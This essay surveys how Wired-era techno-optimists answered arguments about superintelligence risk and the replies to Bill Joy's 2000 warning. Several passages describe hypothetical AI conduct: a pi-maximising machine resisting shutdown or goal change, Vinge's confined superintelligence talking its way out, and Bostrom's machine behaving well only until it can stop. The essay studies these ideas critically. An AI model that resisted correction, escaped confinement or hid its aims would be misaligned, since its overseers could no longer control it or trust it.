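# How the techno-optimists of the Wired era argued against superintelligence risk

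## The Whole Earth and Wired circle, and the claim it argued against

Superintelligence means a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have argued that people could build such a machine, and that it might arrive soon after computers reach human level and might push humanity aside or kill it. Some of the best-known critics of these claims expected a great deal from computers. They wrote for, edited or founded a cluster of institutions in California and New York, including the Whole Earth Catalog, the magazine Wired and the website Edge.org.

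Kevin Kelly, Wired's first executive editor, has been the most persistent of these sceptics. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, each made a separate case. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined them in 2023 and took a harder line. Their positions range from dismissing the danger outright to considering it unlikely but worth some work.

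### From the Catalog to Edge

Stewart Brand started the Whole Earth Catalog in 1968. It reviewed books and tools for people who wanted to run their own lives, many of them on communes, and the first issue listed a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator alongside tents and farming manuals. Kelly recalled in *What Technology Wants*, a 2010 Carnegie Council talk, that the idea was to find the most appropriate tool for whatever people needed to do, and that the small computer turned out to be one. In 1985 Brand and the physician Larry Brilliant opened the WELL, a dial-up discussion system. Grateful Dead fans, who met there to swap tapes, gave it much of its early momentum.

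Other institutions grew out of the same friendships. Kapor and John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, became allies through the WELL, and in 1990 they founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with the programmer John Gilmore to defend free speech and privacy online. In 1996 Brand, the computer designer Danny Hillis and others set up the Long Now Foundation, which is building a clock meant to run for ten thousand years and hosts public bets on long-range predictions. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched Wired in San Francisco in 1993. Kelly was involved in most of these ventures. According to the biographical note in tompeters.com's *Kelly, Kevin*, he ran Whole Earth Review, the magazine that carried on the Catalog's work, from 1984 to 1990, helped launch the WELL, and stayed at Wired until 1999.

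John Seely Brown, who had run Xerox's research laboratory in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid looked back on Wired in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They called the magazine "an enjoyable cheerleader for the digerati", for whom anything new and digital was good and any constraint on technology, above all from government, was an abomination.

Edge.org was quieter and more academic. John Brockman, a New York literary agent whose clients included Brand and many popular science writers, used it to publish conversations and essays by scientists. Invited thinkers comment on essays in its Reality Club section. The process could be casual. According to Brockman's introduction to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), Lanier dropped in during a trip to San Francisco and talked for an hour without interruption. Brockman then asked his contributors for replies of up to 500 words, and eighteen people answered,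 including Brooks, Kelly and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes the risk seriously.

The standard history of the circle is Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). Turner, a Stanford media historian, separates the New Left of the 1960s, which marched and organised, from those he calls New Communalists, who gave up on politics and hoped to change society through shared consciousness and small-scale tools. The New Communalists borrowed the language of cybernetics (the study of feedback and self-regulation in machines and organisms) from Cold War research laboratories. Brand spent decades bringing hippies and engineers together in magazines, at conferences and online.

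An earlier and much angrier account from London, Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* (1995), described a loose alliance of West Coast writers, hackers, capitalists and artists who had combined San Francisco's bohemianism with Silicon Valley's entrepreneurial zeal. They thought the mixture was held together by technological determinism, the belief that new machines would by themselves bring about the society one wanted. Some wanted a democratic forum without censors and others a market without regulators, and the ideology was popular because nobody had to choose between them. Barbrook and Cameron called Wired the "monthly bible" of this class and pointed out that the internet, its favourite proof of what free individuals could do, had depended on federal money for most of its first twenty years. Rossetto answered that they knew nothing about economics.

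The two histories differ on where the distrust of government came from. Barbrook and Cameron saw former New Left radicals drifting to the right. The communards Turner describes had never put much hope in the state, which helps explain why Wired's writers got on well with free-market Republicans. On either account, the people who later heard warnings about a single all-powerful machine had spent years arguing that central control does not work.

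### Technology as something that grows

The fullest statement of that outlook is Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), a long survey of beehives, ecosystems, robots, markets and computer simulations. Kelly thought that all of these run on common principles, and that engineers will have to copy those principles to build anything very complicated. He begins the first chapter, *The Made and the Born*, inside a sealed glass capsule, a test module for living in space. Plants and marsh microbes recycle his air and water, ducts and fans keep the plants going, and neither the plants nor the machinery could keep him alive without the other. He draws a much broader conclusion from this, writing later in the chapter that clockwork logic builds only simple contraptions and that "no logic except bio-logic can assemble a thinking device".

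Howard Rheingold, who followed Kelly as editor of Whole Earth Review, read *Out of Control* as an answer to the Catalog. In his review, he connected it to Brand's old challenge, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it", and reported Kelly's remark that he could have called the book *Whole Systems*.

Kelly closes with nine rules, *The Nine Laws of God*, and several of them bear directly on superintelligence:

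- "Control from the bottom up." In a network where everything happens at once, fast-moving problems route around any central authority, so order has to come from many small local acts.
- "Grow by chunking." A complex system that works has to start as a simple system that works. Kelly names intelligence, along with a market economy, as a thing nobody can install all at once.
- "Pursue no optima; have multiple goals." A large system cannot maximise any one function. It survives by doing a multitude of things well enough.
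- "Cultivate increasing returns." Whatever alters its surroundings so as to produce more of itself gains strength, and all large, lasting systems do this.

The first three rules make it seem biologically implausible that a lone machine could redesign itself to supremacy in pursuit of one goal. The fourth is less reassuring, since it describes systems that spread and take over their surroundings whatever their other purposes.

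Kelly still believed that machines could have minds. Elon University, which collects predictions from the early internet, records his forecast of machines that "become alive, smart, and evolve", and of a global mind made of computers and human brains together. He also told his readers that to get the benefits of such machines, they would have to give them guidelines and self-governance, and relinquish some of their own control. Someone worried about superintelligence could accept nearly all of this but draw the opposite conclusion, that it is a problem if the most capable machines are the ones nobody fully controls.

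Kelly's nine rules are generalisations from examples. He presented them as the broadest he could find and did not claim that they were complete. They describe how complex systems have arisen so far, mostly under natural selection, which is slow. Another contributor to Whole Earth Review had already disputed the idea that a system designed by minds must also grow slowly.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Whole Earth Review (1993) printed a slightly changed version in its winter issue, followed by a piece by the neurobiologist William Calvin, "Cautions on the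 Superhuman Transition".

In the magazine's introduction to Vinge's essay, the writer says that the idea "has haunted me since I first read of it". The writer was almost certainly Brand, because he mentions having guest-edited a recent issue, and the Fall 1993 issue names Brand as guest editor of the previous one. So Brand, the founder of the Catalog, probably commissioned the most influential early statement of the view that his friends disputed for the next thirty years.

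By singularity Vinge meant the point at which existing models of the world stop working because something smarter than people is driving events. The term is usually used in a similar sense, for the point at which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for prediction. He saw four ways it could happen. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so, or people might become superhuman through close links with machines or through biology. He expected linking people with machines, which he called intelligence amplification, to be much easier than building a mind from nothing. This part of the essay fits the Catalog's faith in tools. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still ahead.

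Vinge used evolution to argue that machines would speed up progress. Animals adapt, but seldom faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can run such tests in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run them faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. This directly counters Kelly's rule about chunking, though Vinge wrote first. But it is only an analogy. Many discoveries depend on experiments that nobody can run in their head, and Vinge did not say how much of progress depends on them.

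The circle continued to publish both sides. In April 2000 Wired printed Bill Joy's warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and in the same year it printed Lanier's manifesto against the belief in runaway machines. In December 2002 the novelist Charlie Stross (2002) told a mailing list that Whole Earth was planning an entire issue on the singularity and had invited both Vinge and Lanier.

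### The argument in steps

The core of the argument that all these sceptics were answering dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, set it out in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The term now refers to the hypothesis that machines able to improve machines would set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability.

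Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that thinks twice as fast, and each successor can do the same job again in half the time. The steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Now suppose each new design is also twice as hard to find as the last. The extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, so every step takes two years and progress continues at a steady pace with no explosion. Good's premise that design is an intellectual activity is hard to deny, but the pace depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and his definition cannot settle that.

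Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not affect his reasoning. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had passed over the disturbing part, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

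An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since a vastly superior machine might be kind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two remaining steps in the argument for catastrophe. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and he argues that this skill does not make the goal good. The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources, preserve themselves and keep their goals unchanged.

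A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can has a reason to acquire computers, and the energy and land to run them, because more computers mean more digits. It also has a reason to stop its owners from switching it off or giving it a nicer goal, since either would mean fewer digits. This is true even though its goal doesn't mention people and it need not hate anyone. Bostrom worries that if a system had these reasons and could outplan all its opponents, humanity would lose control as a side effect.

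Both theses have limits. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible in principle, and it leaves open which goals engineers will produce. Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to seek resources, but other goals or ordinary drawbacks may outweigh that reason. It also applies most strongly to a machine that maximises something without limit, which makes Kelly's rule about multiple goals a partial objection. The objection is only partial because a system that tries to do twenty things well enough still does them better with more resources and worse if someone turns it off.

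### A shared root?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the origins of the whole debate. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the drive to build general machine intelligence grew out of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ideals of these movements back to Anglo-American eugenics. They place people who promise a machine-made utopia and people who expect extinction in the same tradition, because both groups believe that superintelligence is coming and that the human future depends on it.

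The genealogy has some basis. Barbrook and Cameron already described the Extropians, who hoped to escape the limits of the human body through technology, as the extreme wing of the Californian faith. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Bostrom, to debate Vinge's idea. After thirteen had commented and Vinge had replied, Hanson opened the discussion to everyone on the Extropians' email list (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). People close to Wired also noticed the connection. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that euphoria and gloom about technology rest on the same determinist logic, and Lanier complained in 2014 that those who welcome a machine takeover and those who dread it share a mistaken premise.

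But a common ancestry does not show that an argument is wrong. This circle is also a difficult test for the thesis, because its members shared the same Californian influences and expected wonders from computers, yet many rejected the premise that boosters and doomers are supposed to share. Gebru and Torres gain support if the circle's optimism turns out to depend on superintelligence after all. Otherwise, "boosterism" covers at least two views with different roots.

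### Three ways to doubt it

People who reject the risk argument may dispute different steps of it. Vinge's essay already contains an example of each kind of objection.

One objection was that superintelligence cannot happen. Vinge mentions the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle, who holds that manipulating symbols is not the same as understanding them. Penrose's view is more useful against the risk argument, because if he is right, there are things machines will never do. Even if Searle is right, a machine could still outplan everyone without understanding anything, which would be just as dangerous. Barbrook and Cameron, who were critics of Wired, also contradicted the assumption that Good's argument starts from. They wrote that technology can never remove the need for humans to invent,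 build and maintain the machines.

*It will be slow.* In 1992 Thinking Machines, a company Hillis had co-founded, held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Vinge reports that most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case existing hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway might never come. Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers kept adding computing power by running more processors in parallel, so the leveling off he described never clearly appeared. Doubts about speed can also rest on how long experiments take or how long people need to put an invention to use. Most versions of the objection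 allow that machines may eventually reach superhuman intelligence.

*It will not be dangerous.* Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were near and that they threatened the existing order, but thought that people could confine them, physically or by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He added that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. Others doubt the danger for reasons unrelated to confinement, either denying orthogonality or saying that machines have no drives unless someone puts them there.

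Some of these positions are easier to test than others. A single machine that does the supposedly impossible thing refutes the claim that it cannot be done. A claim about speed can be checked only if it includes a rate and a date, and many of the sceptics gave neither. Claims about safety are the hardest to test, whichever side makes them. Bostrom argued that a capable machine with the wrong goals would behave well for as long as it needed to. On that argument, years of harmless behaviour from weaker machines are little evidence of how stronger ones will behave, which also makes his warning hard to refute.

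Many writers hold more than one of these views and switch between them, sometimes within a page. The views don't always fit together. Someone who is sure that machines will never think, for example, has little reason to argue that they will be friendly. The views also have different practical consequences. Someone who only expects slow progress can still want research on control to start now, while someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will see that research as a waste of money.

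## Replies to Bill Joy's warning in Wired, 2000

In April 2000, after seven years of promoting digital technology, Wired published a warning that technology might wipe out the human species. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a new kind of danger. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research on the parts of these fields that are too dangerous to pursue.

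Joy said his alarm began in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar at the technology writer George Gilder's Telecosm conference. Ray Kurzweil, inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil too much to ignore it. Gilder and Kurzweil both later wrote replies to Joy.

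### Joy's argument

Joy began by comparing the new technologies with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb took rare materials, closely guarded information and a large industrial effort, so only states could do it. He thought the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so small groups and even individuals could use them for mass destruction. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a self-replicating microscopic machine could also spread from a single release. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, and Joy saw no profit for them in publicising the dangers.

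Joy's warning about robots depended on computing power. He had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that the trend could last another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 machines could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which amounts to twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. Joy took this to be roughly human-level computing power and concluded that an intelligent robot might be possible by then. From there he saw "only a small step to a robot species".

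Joy took his account of what would happen next from two sources. The first was a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the passage had some merit. It describes people handing over more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. The second was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries in a free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Both stories require only that machines be better than people at most things and that people keep choosing them, without an intelligence explosion or a machine with a strange goal.

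Joy raised this material with Danny Hillis, his friend from the Long Now Foundation, over dinner in Los Angeles. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That may well be right, but it is little comfort if the danger is the one in Kaczynski's passage, where people get used to each gradual step.

Joy considered other remedies before he settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. When others proposed colonising space, he asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and suspected that the same problems would follow the colonists. Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield to protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body. Joy replied that the shield could malfunction, as immune systems do, and attack the biosphere. His model for relinquishment was the American decision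 to abandon biological weapons unconditionally, which preceded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He admitted that inspecting commercial technologies would be much harder, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

Joy thought molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative within the decade, and that a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was likely within twenty years. Neither happened, though his date for intelligent robots has not arrived yet. The biological weapons precedent is also weaker than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it.

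The weakest step in the argument about robots is the inference that more computing power will lead to intelligence. Joy himself had doubts about it. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and he had struggled for his whole career to make software reliable. Later that year, Jaron Lanier turned this difficulty with software into a general argument against runaway machines. Joy instead thought that if people are bad at building reliable systems, they should expect powerful ones to go wrong.

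### The atomic house

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied almost at once with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, published on 13 April 2000, which they expanded into the 2001 chapter *Don't Count Society Out*. They agreed that Joy had raised important questions and was no Luddite, but argued that he saw the technology very clearly without seeing anything that might control it.

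The chapter begins with a 1940 forecast by R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, who told readers of a popular magazine that uranium-235 would soon heat, light and power their homes. He predicted that a plant the size of a typewriter would run the family car, though most families would prefer their nuclear rocket. He expected cheap energy to then do away with classes, cities and nations. Langer conceded that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

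Brown and Duguid thought Joy was counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million" when he went from replicating molecules to a robot species. They found the same habit in forecasts about atomic power. A 1945 book explained how manufacturers would replace all thirty million American cars with atomic ones in a few years, although nobody had built an atomic engine. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about a hundred.

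They called the underlying error tunnel vision, meaning that a forecaster projects a technology's path as if nothing else affected it. This overlooks the engineering problems between a demonstration and a product, and everyone outside the laboratory who has a say, including regulators, protesters, rival industries and neighbours. Nuclear power met all of these obstacles. Engineers ran into unforeseen problems, coal and gas producers defended their business, and the public grew frightened.

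This is a good reason to distrust Joy's dates, and the sceptics were right about nanotechnology. Brown and Duguid knew the field firsthand, because Drexler and Ralph Merkle had worked with them on simulations of molecular machines at Xerox's research centre. The simulations showed that such machines were possible in theory, but nobody had worked out in detail how to build one.

Forecasters have also failed to foresee rapid change. Brown and Duguid themselves say that hardly anyone predicts explosive growth when it does happen, as it did with the World Wide Web after the release of the Mosaic browser. Nick Bostrom uses an example from nuclear physics in a later paper. In 1933 Lord Rutherford, a founder of the subject, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard was so annoyed to read this in the newspaper that he went for a walk, during which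 he thought of the chain reaction that makes both reactors and bombs possible. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Together, Langer's mistake about the atomic house and Rutherford's about nuclear energy suggest that forecasts about new technology deserve wide error bars in both directions, which is less reassuring than Langer's mistake alone.

### Endings that never came

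Brown and Duguid also placed Joy's title in a tradition they called endism, the tendency of futurists to insist that a new technology will end some old way of doing things. Pundits had already announced the end of the book, the city, the nation-state, the corporation and even distance, and Joy's title added humanity to the list.

They checked one of these predictions. For years people had said that computers would free workers from large organisations and let them set up on their own at home. The internet should have made this happen quickly. Yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of self-employed people outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, when Americans were going online in large numbers. This was the first fall over a five-year span since 1960.

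Brown and Duguid rejected the determinism they found in both enthusiasts and pessimists, and proposed instead that technology and society co-evolve, each continually changing the other. The printing press and the railway changed society profoundly, but courts, markets, governments and social movements also redirected these technologies.

Their best evidence was genetically modified food, whose setbacks nobody could have predicted by looking only at the technology. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents had thought it was unstoppable. Then Indian protesters attacked companies that sold engineered seeds, European regulators and campaigners put up obstacles, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with grain that StarLink had contaminated.

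The food example shows that society can slow down a rich industry, and also what kind of technology it slows down most easily. Food companies need licences and customers, and the customers could refuse to buy. Someone who wants to release a virus needs neither. Capable machines have customers, but in Kaczynski's and Moravec's scenarios the customers are pleased, at least at first. The co-evolution of society and technology can then speed up the technology, because each useful machine gives people a reason to rearrange their affairs around the next.

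### Replication needs a home

Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were so dangerous because their products could replicate themselves. Brown and Duguid pointed out that people had feared runaway replication before, in the form of human population growth. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population grows by doubling while food grows by equal additions. A population that doubled every twenty-five years would grow 256-fold in two centuries, while a food supply that added its original amount every twenty-five years would grow only ninefold. World population actually grew about sixfold, and farming kept pace. Malthus had not accounted for better agriculture or for city families wanting fewer children. Brown and Duguid argued that his error also did harm by helping to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

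They then argued more generally that nothing can replicate without a suitable environment. Tropical seaweed from aquariums was spreading over the sea floor off France and California because it had found a niche with no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Artificial replicators would be far more delicate, at least at first, and Merkle said they worked only in carefully controlled artificial environments. Whoever controls the environment therefore controls the replicator. People have long used this kind of control, through quarantine, sewers, hand-washing and laws about where to bury the dead. A computer user facing a virus can always disconnect from the network or switch off the machine.

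This is a strong argument about accidents with simple replicators. It is weaker against a machine that can plan, because such a machine operates in the ordinary human world of electricity, networks and money, which people can't make hostile to machines without making it hostile to themselves. Kaczynski makes the same point about turning the machines off in the passage Joy printed in full. Brown and Duguid accepted that rich societies had become remarkably dependent on fragile computer networks, but replied that a threat to the networks is not a threat to the existence of humanity. Their reply addresses the worry about computer viruses, but only partly addresses the worry that people will be unable to do without machines that run their affairs.

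### Assistants, and a vote of zero

Brown and Duguid did not expect machines of that kind soon. The software agents of the day, or "bots", searched the internet and sorted what they found, which people do badly. But they were inept at the things people do well, which require judgement, taste, initiative and understanding that nobody can write down. Brown and Duguid therefore thought it better to see bots as complements to people than as rivals. They expected bots to improve along a different path, without necessarily becoming more human.

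Brown and Duguid also argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and so would lack common sense for a long time. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language and social skills of a five-year-old. This was a fair description of 2000, but it is now a weak reason for confidence, because today's AI systems get nearly all of their abilities by learning from examples and can hold conversations on almost any subject. The point about complements doesn't depend on those limits, but it overlooks that a tool that complements its owner may still be a rival to someone else, as a weapon or an automated competitor is. A machine can also compete with people for resources without resembling them, as Moravec's robots do when they take over by being better at business.

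The chapter then cites a poll of experts at Humanoids 2000, a robotics conference at MIT. They rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. Brown and Duguid took the result from a New York Times report and don't report how many people voted or how much they disagreed. Because "eventually" sets no time limit, a zero is a much stronger claim than the view that Joy's 2030 was too early. People who build humanoid robots know better than anyone how hard it is to make one walk across a room, which gives them authority about the next few years of robotics but less about what software without a body might do in fifty years.

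Brown and Duguid's own conclusion was milder than the poll. They wrote that the ties between people, technology and environment do not guarantee humanity a secure future, though they offer its best hope. They called for new institutions, on the scale of those that Americans invented in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb. They also thought that warnings like Joy's help to prevent what they predict, because society acts on them and the prophet then looks foolish. This view is sensible, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle, because if no disaster comes, Joy may have been wrong or people may have listened to him. In holding it, Brown and Duguid also concede that someone has to work to prevent the disaster, which is most of what Joy wanted.

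### The case for open development

Gilder and Richard Vigilante replied in the March 2001 issue of the American Spectator, a conservative magazine. They were much more hostile to Joy's remedy than Brown and Duguid had been, and more confident that the danger was imaginary.

Their technical objection was that engineers design computers from the top down and that computers do not evolve by themselves, so computers lack what a robot species would need to improve by mutation and selection. Gilder later restated the objection in terms of determinism, remarking that machines that surprise people are probably breaking down (Mind Matters, 2018).

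The objection applies to Joy, who imagined an intelligent robot making "evolved copies of itself". But it doesn't address the older argument about an intelligence explosion, in which nothing has to evolve. I. J. Good's machine designs its successor from the top down, just as Gilder and Vigilante say engineers do. Top-down design also doesn't keep the designer ahead of the machine. A programmer can design every part of a good chess program and still lose to it. Engineers now build large AI systems by specifying a learning procedure that adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. People still choose the data, pay for the hardware and start the process, so Gilder and Vigilante are right that computers haven't evolved by themselves, but that fact supports less than they had hoped.

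They objected on political grounds that relinquishment would require a surveillance state. To stop people from pursuing knowledge, a government has to know what they are pursuing, in every laboratory and on every computer. Joy had partly admitted this when he wrote about verification and privacy, but he thought the sacrifice worthwhile. Brown and Duguid had also warned that people who overestimate a threat may come to see civil liberties as an expendable luxury. This is the best argument in the American Spectator reply, and it doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

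Gilder and Vigilante opposed relinquishment and wanted many developers to work in the open. They argued that the more people understand a technology, the more of them can notice trouble and build defences. Brown and Duguid had similarly observed that the internet connections that let a virus spread also let the cure spread. The argument is plausible for software because anyone can copy a repair at almost no cost. Gilder and the people who took the risk seriously disagreed about whether other technologies are like software in this respect.

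### Kurzweil between the camps

Kurzweil, who had set off Joy's alarm, said he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies but rejected his remedy. He took this position in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001), a January 2001 exchange with Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science.

Kurzweil had practical reasons for rejecting Joy's proposal to give up research. He argued that miniaturisation in every field was leading to nanotechnology, and that thousands of unrelated projects were pursuing it, so there was nothing in particular to give up. A country that abandoned technological progress would also ruin its economy. And if law-abiding researchers stopped, the work would go underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. Kurzweil preferred a mixture of professional guidelines, regulation, defences specific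 to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. His support for surveillance separates him from Gilder and Vigilante, who had treated it as the reason to leave research alone.

Dertouzos had argued that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone reproduce. Kurzweil replied that machines did not need human intelligence to be dangerous, since computer viruses were stupid and still copied themselves and did damage. The example is also awkward for Gilder and Vigilante, because a programmer designs a virus from the top down and it escapes its author's control without ever evolving.

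Kurzweil also argued that most people, when they forecast, assume progress will continue at its current rate, when the rate itself keeps rising. He estimated that it was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The figure can be reconstructed by assuming that progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years' worth. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the same method would give 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 1,240 years' worth. There is also no agreed unit of progress, so it is unclear what measurement could confirm the doubling.

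Dertouzos argued that the number of transistors grows exponentially, but people use the transistors, and "that's where exponential change stops". Word processors, he said, had not helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil's claim that faster technology automatically means faster human progress, but it doesn't address the case Joy feared, in which machines use the transistors for themselves. Dertouzos wrote that there was no basis for asserting or denying that machines would ever be intelligent, and that anyone who did either was stating a belief.

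He was less careful about misuse. He argued that the devils are inside people, so the ratio of evil to good uses of a technology matches the ratio of evil to good people, which stays about the same through the ages. Even if that ratio is constant, harm can rise steeply because it also depends on what each person can do, which was Joy's point in his comparison with nuclear weapons. If one person in ten million would kill as many others as possible, there are 600 such people among six billion. They would kill a few thousand people with knives, but might kill hundreds of millions with home-made plagues.

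### Bostrom on which technology comes first

Nick Bostrom gave the warning a more systematic form in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He tentatively ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, as a starting point for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a simulation that someone shuts down.

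Bostrom largely agreed with Brown and Duguid about accidents. Careful engineers could make tiny replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, or keep them in sealed environments, so he ranked accidental release well below misuse. But a malicious builder would leave out these precautions and try to make a replicator that thrives on ordinary dirt, so the argument that people can control a replicator's environment holds only if its maker cooperates.

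Bostrom also thought that a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than an effective defence against one, which implies a period in which the weapon exists without a defence. A comparable case had already occurred in biology, when Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work in the open literature, which alerted everyone to the hazard, as Gilder and Vigilante would have wanted, but also showed them how to make the virus.

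In the short paragraph on superintelligence, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The example is close to the machine that calculates digits of pi. Such a machine has not evolved, has no society and doesn't see people as rivals. Its designers gave it its goal from the top down and got the goal wrong. So the reassurances from Gilder and Vigilante and from Brown and Duguid, whatever they are worth against a robot species, do not apply to it. The example does assume that a machine could be capable enough to do this, which all of them doubted.

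Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" rather than relinquishment. He wanted to speed up protective technologies so that they are ready before the dangerous ones, and to slow the dangerous ones where possible. This avoids Kurzweil's objection that nobody can stop a whole field, since it only requires one project to move faster than another. But someone still has to know in advance which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. Joy thought that shields against these technologies would be as dangerous as the technologies themselves, and if so, there would be no safe protective technology to speed up.

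### When openness does not help

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom challenges the assumption that people can always manage a technology after inventing it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

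He illustrates it with an alternative history. Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. But suppose physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard discovers this in 1933. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Sooner or later any science student could work it out, and some would use it to destroy cities.

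In Bostrom's story of a bomb made with glass and a battery, a larger community of open developers makes things worse, because everyone who learns the recipe is another possible attacker and no number of well-informed defenders can undo an explosion. Openness helps defenders when they can find a repair, copy it easily and install it before much harm is done. These conditions often hold for software, but none holds for the bomb. Bostrom concludes that policymakers should not assume complete scientific openness is always best. He doesn't claim that secrecy is always better, and secrecy also fails in his story.

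The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

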